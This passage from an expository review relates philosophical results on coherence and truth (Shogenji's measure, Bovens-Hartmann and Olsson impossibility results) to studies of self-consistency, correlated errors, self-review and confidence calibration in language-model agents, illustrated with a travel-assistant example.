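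Lewis also went too far in holding that we don't need to know how credible the reports are, as long as they have some credibility. Enough independent witnesses will make the claim probable, but how many it takes depends on how reliable they are. Five were enough to reach 88% when the rates were 70% and 30%. If the rates were 55% and 50%, it would take 45.

### Putting a number on coherence

If coherence could be measured, we might hope to read the probability of a set of beliefs from its score. Tomoji Shogenji proposed the best-known measure in 1999. It divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated:

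$$C(A_1,\dots,A_n)=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n)}.$$

A score of 1 means the claims have no bearing on one another, and 0 means they can't all be true. If two witnesses to a robbery with ten equally likely suspects both say that Steve did it, the score is $0.1/(0.1\times0.1)=10$. If both say it was Steve, Martin or David, the score is $0.3/(0.3\times0.3)$, or about 3.3. Agreement on a more specific claim therefore gets a higher score.

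David Glass and Olsson separately proposed a rival measure, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives both pairs of witnesses a score of 1, because the witnesses in each pair agree completely. Olsson suggests that his measure captures how much claims agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking the agreement is.

Both measures depend only on the content of the reports. The five witness reports above have a Shogenji score of $1/0.1^4$, or 10,000, whether the witnesses saw the event separately or repeated one another. Researchers therefore assume that the sources are independent and somewhat credible, since otherwise they could not hope to find a link between coherence and truth.

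Whether a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true depends on which probability we use. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence can't indicate truth, because adding a belief can make a set more coherent but less probable. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit badly together. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit, but all three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, explains the reply he developed with Luc Bovens, that we should ask how probable the claims are given that someone has reported or believed them. A third report is also new evidence, so the larger set can be more probable.

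### Two impossibility results

A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if a more coherent set of reported claims is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Two results show that no useful measure is truth-conducive, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false. Let $x$ be how often a source reports a false claim divided by how often it reports a true one. When sources report all three claims, the probability that all are true is

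$$\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3}.$$

Reliability is $1-x$, and all the sources are equally reliable.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability at reliability 0.9 | Probability at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

With very reliable sources, the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. With less reliable sources, two false claims also become a serious danger, and these are much more likely in the second set, so the ranking of the two sets reverses. A measure based only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the sets the same way however reliable the sources are, so its ranking is wrong at one of the two levels of reliability.

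Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, gets a similar result from just two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable or asserts the claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability $h$. If each has a probability $r$ of being reliable, the claim's probability after both reports is

$$\frac{\big(h+r(1-h)\big)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}.$$

The robbery shows what follows.

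| What both witnesses say | Shogenji score | Probability if $r$ is 50% | Probability if $r$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve did it" | 10 | 93% | 33% |
| "Steve, Martin or David did it" | 3.3 | 89% | 45% |

Two witnesses who answer at random seldom give the same name, so it is strong evidence when both name Steve. But that claim also starts from a lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. Olsson proves that any measure that distinguishes between such cases will sometimes rank them wrongly. The overlap measure avoids the problem here only because it gives every such pair a score of 1, however probable the claim is.

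"Other things being equal" means something different in each result. Both results hold the reliability of the sources fixed, because otherwise a less coherent set could be more probable just because better witnesses reported it. Bovens and Hartmann also fix the prior probability that all the claims are true, at 5% for both of their sets. Olsson lets it vary. He argues that it isn't a separate factor, because it helps determine coherence on measures such as Shogenji's. If he held it fixed in his two-witness case, coherence couldn't vary.

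### What the replies save

Several philosophers reject these conditions. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann's conditions are not clearly appropriate, and that other plausible conditions avoid their result. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, also look for ways around both results. This approach is reasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we hold enough things fixed, coherence will track truth by definition.

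Olsson also finds a gap in Bovens and Hartmann's proof. A measure could give their two sets the same score, so that neither would count as more coherent. This objection works only if equally coherent sets may differ in probability. Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. In an earlier paper, *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (2005), they proposed replacing the single score with several components.

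Coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb, because the results show that a more coherent set isn't always more probable, but it may usually be. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also more probable for almost all the established measures. Bovens and Hartmann show that, for pairs of claims, greater coherence does go with higher probability on the existing measures if reliability and the prior probability are fixed. But all of this assumes independent sources, so it doesn't support trusting agreement between copies.

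Erik Olsson and Stefan Schubert proposed in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007) that greater coherence might make it more probable that the sources are reliable, even where it doesn't make their claims more probable. They found that Shogenji's measure of coherence has this property in the most basic case.

In the robbery example, if each witness starts with a 50% chance of being reliable, agreement on Steve raises it to 85%, while agreement on the three names raises it only to 68%. Starting from 10%, the figures are 17% and 12%. The more coherent pair of reports gives the higher chance of reliability both times, although at 10% the less coherent claim was more probable. However, Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this in general. The increase also depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second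 merely repeats the first, a 50% chance that the first is reliable stays at 50%.

### One model and one document

Suppose the travel assistant reads on the Lisbon workshop's web page that the workshop starts at 2 p.m. It saves a note of the time in its memory, infers that landing at noon is early enough, and writes an itinerary. A second copy of the same model then checks the itinerary against the page and approves it. The note, inference, itinerary and review all agree with the page, but they all depend on that page and were produced by the same model.

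Suppose that such pages are right 90% of the time. The model systematically misreads 5% of them, perhaps by ignoring a time zone, and makes a random slip in 10% of its readings. A single reading is then right about 77% of the time. If several readings agree, their shared answer is unlikely to be a random slip, and confidence can rise to $0.90\times0.95$, or about 86%. More readings can't raise it further, because they would all repeat any error in the page or systematic misreading.

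Changing only the model or only the document leaves the other as a shared source of error. A different model might not misunderstand the same things, but if it reads the same document, confidence still can't exceed 90%. A second document could expose an error in the first, but the same model might misread both. How often different models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

A moderately reliable independent source can raise confidence more than many readings of the same page. Suppose a colleague who is also attending would say "2 p.m." 70% of the time if that were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. Her saying so would raise confidence from 86% to 98%, provided she didn't get the time from that page too.

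The requirement of individual credibility applies to claims that the page doesn't support at all. If the page gives no finishing time, the model may guess 5 p.m. because workshops often end then. It would make the same guess if this workshop ended at 7 p.m., so the guess adds nothing to what the agent already knew about workshops in general. Storing the guess, booking dinner based on it, or getting ten more answers from the same model adds nothing either.

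So the agent should count independent sources rather than agreeing items. It can ask whether each item would have looked the same if the claim were false. An itinerary copied from the note would have looked the same. The agent can answer this question only if its memory links each item to its source, and that link was missing for Sam's remark about Dana.

An agent can still find real support for an inference by using it to make a prediction and checking whether the prediction holds. If the workshop starts at 2 p.m., the venue's own booking calendar should show the room as occupied from about then. Lewis treated a hypothesis's confirmed consequences much like agreeing witnesses, and held that they too need to be independent.

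Disagreement reveals an error even between items that share a source. If the note gives 2 p.m. and the itinerary gives 3 p.m., at least one of them is wrong, however the agent produced them. A memory system that deletes one of two conflicting notes makes the rest more coherent but removes the evidence of the error. Suppose the witnesses, who assert a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, otherwise deny it. If one asserts the claim and another denies it, the reports cancel out and the probability stays at 10%. An agent that later finds only the assertion would put the probability at 21%. If it found five copies of the assertion and treated them as independent reports, it would put the probability at 88%.

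## Do language models become more consistent in their errors?

Step-by-step reasoning makes a language model's errors more alike, according to an experiment that switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so the models became more reliable overall. Other researchers have found that more consistent models repeat more clinical mistakes, that incoherent probabilities are a sign of error, and that failures vary more when models reason for longer. The researchers measured different kinds of coherence, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

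| Kind of coherence | What has to match | A mismatch in the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Among repeated answers | One model's answers to the same question | It picks the 7:15 flight seven times and the 11:40 three times |
| Between models | Different models' answers to the same question | A second model picks the 11:40 |
| Between author and judge | A model's work and its own later review of it | It writes an itinerary to fit a budget, then rejects it as too expensive |
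| Among probabilities | The model's probabilities for related claims | It gives 60% to landing before eleven and 50% to landing before noon |
| Between belief and action | What the model states and what it does | It gives 80% to the fare falling tomorrow, but buys today |

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Agreement among repeated answers is good evidence only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Althoubi measured how often they do, using two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing anything else, which isolates the effect of reasoning in a way that comparing separately trained models can't. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

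For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, are the same. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, this collision index is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those match. The index is $(4\times3)/(5\times4)=0.6$, and the repeated wrong answer wins a vote by four to three. If the five wrong answers had split into groups of two, two and one, the index would be 0.2 and the right answer would win with three votes.

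The table gives the average index with reasoning off and then on.

| | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.30, 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14, 0.26 | 0.10, 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.59, 0.77 |

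The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons come from only two models, so they are not fully independent, and only six of the rises are statistically significant on their own, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

A model that reasons gets most of the easier questions right, so its remaining errors come from harder ones, where it may be especially likely to give a particular wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which a model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12, so the change in difficulty explains little of the effect.

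A habit such as choosing the first option can't easily explain the multiple-choice results either. The model and prompt were the same in both modes, so reasoning itself would have to strengthen the habit. Althoubi also points out that, on the open-ended questions, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without reasoning. That count would fall whenever a model made fewer mistakes, so the collision index is better evidence.

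### Fewer errors, but more alike

The models were more reliable overall with reasoning. On MATH-500, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.8%, and the larger model's from 85.4% to 95.8%. Across the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half of the answers right fell on average from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Althoubi's counts also roughly show which effect was larger. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 135 questions without reasoning and to 100 with it. If we draw two wrong answers from each of these questions, we should expect about $135\times0.65=88$ matching pairs without reasoning and $100\times0.77=77$ with it. On MATH-500, the expected number falls from 44 to 13, and it falls in all nine comparisons for which Althoubi gives the counts. A reasoning model is therefore more likely to repeat a given error when someone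 asks again, but repeated errors are rarer overall.

The concentration of errors seems to weaken agreement as a confidence signal. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 without reasoning to 0.92 with it on MATH-500, and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks together. The larger model showed similar drops. This drop isn't well established, because it appeared on only three of the five benchmarks taken separately. In Althoubi's wider set of eight models, when a minority of the eight answers were right, a vote still found the right answer in 14.4% of cases for the ordinary models and 9.8% for the reasoning models. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

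Reasoning may affect token probabilities more. Althoubi fitted a score that combined six confidence signals. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens raised the score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Althoubi's suggested explanation, like that of Damani and colleagues, is that the model settles on an answer while it reasons. The reversal didn't appear in the larger model.

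### Errors that survive every repetition

In 2025, Tan and colleagues studied cases in which a model's sampled answers to a question were all wrong and all had the same meaning. According to Althoubi, they sampled fifteen answers per question, and semantic entropy detected these consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied. The consistent errors were no rarer in larger models.

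A result below 0.5 almost follows from the definition. These errors have a semantic entropy of zero, so no right answer can look more certain, and some will look less certain. The practical question is how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted the consistent errors that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made on finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They then scored the agreement between answers from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as consistent.

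| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Inconsistency was a useful warning, since inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But the models answered consistently about 90% of the time, so 60% of the wrong answers were consistent. An agent that accepted only consistent answers would reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

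A stricter threshold would hardly help, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Wrong answer keys could account for some of these cases, since a model that was right would give the same answer each time and be marked wrong. The researchers used professional exam questions partly to avoid this problem. They tested only finance, so the 60% may not apply to other fields.

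Agreement between a model's answers can be much less trustworthy on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding analysed 265,000 answers by models in the GPT-4.1 family to science and competition mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's fifty answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement on 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

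These data come from an assignment that 53 people completed in a graduate computer science course, which is a weakness because the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did (89% against 82% on average), although both got 48% of the questions right. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller model.

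An agent therefore can't treat its level of agreement as the probability that an answer is correct. When agreement was high, the chance of error was 6% in the finance tests and 48% for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. Most of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. A developer would have to measure the error rate at a given level of agreement on the kind of task the agent does.

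Ding also found evidence that reasoning can make agreement more trustworthy. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 mini got 28% of its high-agreement science answers wrong, compared with 39% without that instruction. Average agreement hardly changed. The model made fewer mistakes, as in Althoubi's experiment, but here its high-agreement answers also became more accurate.

### Why more samples may not help

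A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer because that is the answer it gives most often. Suppose it gives the wrong answer A 50% of the time, the right answer B 30% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. B may well win a vote among three samples, but A will almost certainly win among a hundred. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, but doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

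Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities such preferences can explain. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from all runs but one, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the result with the remaining run.

In Ding's data, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Preferences that varied from run to run could more than account for the rest, and they may have varied because participants wrote different prompts. The researchers also tested five open models with a single procedure, and in that dataset fixed preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement. Both the models and the procedure differed between the two datasets, so the difference in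 results can't be attributed to either one alone.

Repeated answers from the open models therefore behave like separate draws from one lopsided distribution. They aren't copied from one another, but the same bias affects them all, so they don't meet the independence condition that makes agreement among witnesses valuable.

Different models can share preferences too. In the finance tests, Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both models were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as they calculated for models that err independently. Their calculation doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, which would produce some overlap even between unrelated models. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time (cited in Zhang and colleagues' study of wrong majorities). Similarly, the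 three coding models jointly predicted success on tasks they mostly failed.

Models' errors become even more alike when the models share a source. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement of up to 0.96 among three models from different developers when they read the same false context, and nearly all their answers were wrong.

### Models that approve their own work

When an agent approves its own work, it is agreeing with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this self-agreement in ten models released up to late 2025. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. In others, it wrote an example of a concept, or an explanation with a particular flaw, and later judged whether what it had written fitted the description. The researchers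 scored agreement so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect consistency.

The researchers then compared the models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

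This result concerns differences between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept (p = 0.66). With only ten models, some other difference between them could easily explain the association. The association also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests, which concerned correct answers with incomplete reasoning.

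The most obvious alternative explanation is that models tend to approve things. Many of the tests count a model as consistent when it approves its own output. A model that approves almost everything would score high on these tests, and would probably also fail to flag a missing safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. The result is still a reason not to choose a model to review its own work just because it usually agrees with itself.

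### Contradictions as a warning

Contradictions between probabilities provide the best evidence in favour of coherence. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will stay open. A model gives a 26% chance that the newspaper is careful. It puts the chance of closure at 11% if the newspaper is careful and 37% if it is careless. These numbers imply an overall chance of closure of

$$0.26\times0.11+0.74\times0.37\approx0.30.$$

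If the model answers 45% when someone asks directly whether the factory will close, at least one of its numbers must be wrong, whatever happens to the factory.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put such questions to seven recent models, asking for each probability in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of less than two percentage points between the direct and the implied answer. Within every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Measured in log-odds, direct answers with large gaps were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those with small gaps.

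Potash notes that part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But answers that match can both be wrong. Even where the models were nearly coherent, their direct answers missed the truth by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. A small gap is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right than a large gap is that it's wrong.

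An agent can remove the contradiction between its answers and still be wrong. The implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Always replacing the direct answer with the implied one would make an agent perfectly coherent on these questions, but it would raise the average error for four of the seven models.

Potash reworded the questions and found that contradictions can have different causes. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of the same average size, but more of its incoherence persisted across wordings. Models that reasoned longer were not always more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third.

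In some cases, models would have predicted better if they had obeyed the rules of probability. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, had seven models estimate the probability of diabetes from some of a patient's measurements, and again after seeing the rest. They also asked each model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the updated probability from the model's own answers. For six of the seven models, this calculated probability predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own updated estimate, which was even worse than its first estimate. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones.

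Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on open questions from a forecasting site and showed them the market's odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated beliefs favoured, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most of their bets. Yet the directions of the bets remained highly correlated when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, so someone who looked only at the bets would have called these models consistent. Even if an agent's statements are well calibrated, its actions may not fit them.

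Matta, Naphade and Zou argue in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that calibration is too weak a requirement. For example, an assistant that rates everything at 50% can be calibrated, but it would give each of three flights a 50% chance of being the single cheapest, which adds up to 150%. On their benchmark, CoherenceBench, models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common ways of reducing calibration error left such violations unchanged.

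Matta and colleagues are right to treat coherence as a requirement, because probabilities that contradict one another can't all be correct. They trained a model by penalizing sets of probabilities that would lead it to accept bets it was certain to lose. This made its probabilities more coherent than training on the Brier score did. But coherent beliefs can still be false, so such training can't replace checking them against the world.

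### Do failures become less coherent with longer reasoning?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of Althoubi's result. It splits a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, how much its individual answers differ from that average. It measures incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time.

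This share can rise even if a model's wrong answers remain identical. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If each answer counts as a full vote for one option, the average squared error is $2(1-p)$ and the part due to bias is $2(1-p)^2$. The share due to variance is then

$$1-\frac{2(1-p)^2}{2(1-p)}=p.$$

If the model's accuracy improves from 20% to 60%, its incoherence on this measure rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The collision index stays at 1 because any two wrong answers still match. So the two measures can move in opposite directions without the results conflicting.

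The difference between the measures doesn't explain everything. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. For each science question, they compared a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers. On coding tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

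However, a model may reason for longer because the problem is hard for it, which is different from a user switching reasoning on. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell somewhat, which fits better with Althoubi's result. Althoubi also cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied and less accurate. These results suggest that ordinary reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent, but that unusually long or forced reasoning can have the opposite effect.

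Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed about the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. The findings suggest that when an agent fails at a long task, repeating the attempt may expose the failure. It won't always do so, because an agent can repeat the same error. Mehta's coding agents misread a bug the same way in all five attempts.

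### When can coherence rise while reliability falls?

An agent's beliefs can become more coherent but less reliable if some process makes them more alike without checking them, and spreads more mistakes than it corrects. In Althoubi's experiment, reasoning made errors more alike, but it corrected so many of them that reliability rose.

A memory system could easily get a worse result. Suppose an assistant's memory contains notes on 100 facts about a user. The notes agree on 80 facts and are right about 72 of them. They conflict on the other 20, so the assistant asks the user and gets the right answers. It therefore acts correctly on 92 facts.

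A developer then adds a clean-up step that resolves each conflict by keeping the version with more notes. In 12 of the 20 conflicts, the wrong version has more notes because the assistant copied its own guess into several places. The share of facts without a conflict rises from 80% to 100%, but the assistant is now right about only 80 facts.

If the clean-up counted independent sources instead of copies and settled 19 of the 20 conflicts correctly, the assistant would be right about 91 facts and would spare the user 20 questions. A developer who measured only the number of conflicts couldn't tell the two versions apart.

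An agent runs a similar risk when it keeps the answer most of its samples support, or the draft its own review approves. This selection improves reliability when errors are spread across different answers, as they often are. It does harm when the agent favors a particular wrong answer and the vote is right less often than a single sample would be.

None of the studies discussed here shows coherence rising while reliability falls in one agent over time. Althoubi compared two modes of the same model, and Mancoridis and Hitzig compared different models. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues in which GPT-5.4 solved fewer puzzles as it kept rewriting its lessons. Its reliability fell, but the results don't show whether the lessons became more consistent with one another.

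## Which calibration methods work without retraining the model?

Developers can remove most of an agent's average overconfidence by rescaling its stated confidence to match its past success rate, often with only a few dozen to a few hundred finished tasks. Rescaling doesn't help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones, which takes new information, such as the model's internal state or how its token probabilities changed during the run. Any of these corrections can fail when the model, its tools or its tasks change.

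### Rescaling the stated number

The three common methods all start from past tasks for which the developer knows both the agent's confidence and the outcome. Each method uses these tasks to fit a rule for adjusting the agent's confidence, and the developer applies that rule to later tasks.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds. For a confidence $c$, the log-odds are $\operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and the function $\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ turns them back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

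$$c'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the outcomes that occurred. With $T=2$, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. A larger $T$ moves every confidence closer to 50% without crossing it.

Platt scaling can move confidence past 50%, because it adds a shift $b$ to the stretch $a$:

$$c'=\sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\big).$$

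Isotonic regression replaces each confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, without assuming that the correction follows a particular curve. It only requires that a higher original confidence never get a lower corrected one. If tasks rated 80% succeeded 60% of the time and an equal number rated 90% succeeded 50% of the time, the method merges the two groups and gives both 55%.

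Now suppose the travel assistant has finished 40 bookings. It gave 20 of them a 90% chance of success, and 10 of those succeeded. It gave the other 20 a 70% chance, and 4 of those succeeded. Platt scaling fits these results exactly with $a=1.03$ and $b=-2.26$.

| | 90% becomes | 70% becomes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 90% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Temperature scaling | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.5 |
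| Platt scaling | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Isotonic regression | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0.66 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression fix the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the same 20 bookings still rank above the other 20. Neither method helps identify which ten of the top-rated bookings will fail. Temperature scaling does worse here because neither group of bookings succeeded more than half the time. The best it can do is move every confidence score to 50%, which removes the useful difference between the groups.

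The zeros in the table are too optimistic because they come from the same bookings used to fit the rules. Ten successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%, so new bookings would probably show some error. Platt scaling preserves the ranking only if $a$ is positive. A negative $a$ would reverse the ranking, so Mammen and colleagues prevent their fits from producing one.

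### Rescaling on real agent runs

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compared several confidence estimates on the same runs. Agents answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each, or did household tasks in ALFWorld in up to 50. After every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task, and the researchers rescaled this number with isotonic regression. They also tested the running product of the agent's confidences in its individual steps, and a simple model that used only the number of steps taken.

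Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC, with all steps pooled.

| | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.13, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.29 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.03, 0.59 | 0.01, 0.55 | 0.00, 0.50 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.08, 0.63 | 0.19, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.66 |
| Step number alone | 0.05, 0.56 | 0.02, 0.76 | 0.01, 0.77 |

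Rescaling nearly eliminated the calibration error in all three cases, but it never produced a good ranking. With Llama, the AUROC of 0.29 means higher confidence went with failure. This reversal probably occurred because stated confidence rose late in the runs, when most of the runs still going were failing. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it gave nearly every step the same 11% chance of success.

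The step number looks like the best signal on ALFWorld, because failing runs tend to use all 50 steps while successful ones finish early. But it gives every run at step 20 the same score, so it can help a developer decide when to abandon long runs, but not which of two runs at that step to trust. On HotpotQA, none of the differences in calibration between the agent's own signals and the step number was statistically significant. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, its stated confidence and the product both ranked runs better than the step number did, but were much worse calibrated.

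So no estimate was best everywhere. Lin and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate a way of evaluating methods rather than rank them. They also left out the strongest published predictor, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, because they would have had to test their own reconstruction of it.

Their results show a danger in fitting one rule to all steps. On HotpotQA, Qwen was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth. The single rule reduced the early calibration errors but left the late ones almost unchanged. Late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task. A developer who wants to halt runs that are failing should therefore check calibration at each stage, and could include the step number in the rule.

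Rescaling needs few labelled runs. With 25 HotpotQA runs, it improved calibration in about three quarters of repeated trials, and with 200 it almost always did. More labels did not improve the ranking.

### Learning from the whole run

To separate good attempts from bad ones, a predictor needs information that the stated number lacks. The prompt to look for bugs may have supplied some for two of the coding agents. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, get it from the token probabilities of every step. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), reduces a finished run to 48 features of four kinds:

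- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- what it looks like in the first and last steps
- how long the run and its steps are

A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little. A simple model suits agents because it can learn from few labelled runs, which are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, HTC had a lower average error than neural networks and other more flexible models, and its results varied much less.

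The table compares the reduced version with the token probability of the last step after temperature scaling. Each cell gives the ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

| | Last step, temperature-scaled | HTC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.071, 0.178, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.140, 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.139, 0.258, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.213, 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.436, 0.278, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.090, 0.644 |

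On the first two benchmarks, HTC's main advantage is better discrimination. Its calibration lead is much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, but less impressive than it looks. The scores imply that the agent got roughly one question in ten right, and a predictor that always said 10% would also have a Brier score of 0.09. Temperature scaling probably did badly there because it can't lower confidence below 50%. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed most of the gap.

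The most useful features mostly concerned the first and last steps on GPQA but were spread more evenly across the steps on SimpleQA. A language model judged which answers were right and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

HTC scores a run after it has ended, so the score can be used to reject a bad report but not to stop a payment made during the run. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen made its first mistake on average about a third of the way through, and only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

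### Reading the model's internal state

Mammen and colleagues looked for earlier and stronger signals in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. Their main method, the action probe, takes the final layer's activations at the end of each action and averages them over the attempt. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and feeds them to a logistic regression. A second method uses 28 measures of how far the internal state moves as the agent reasons, acts and reads the result.

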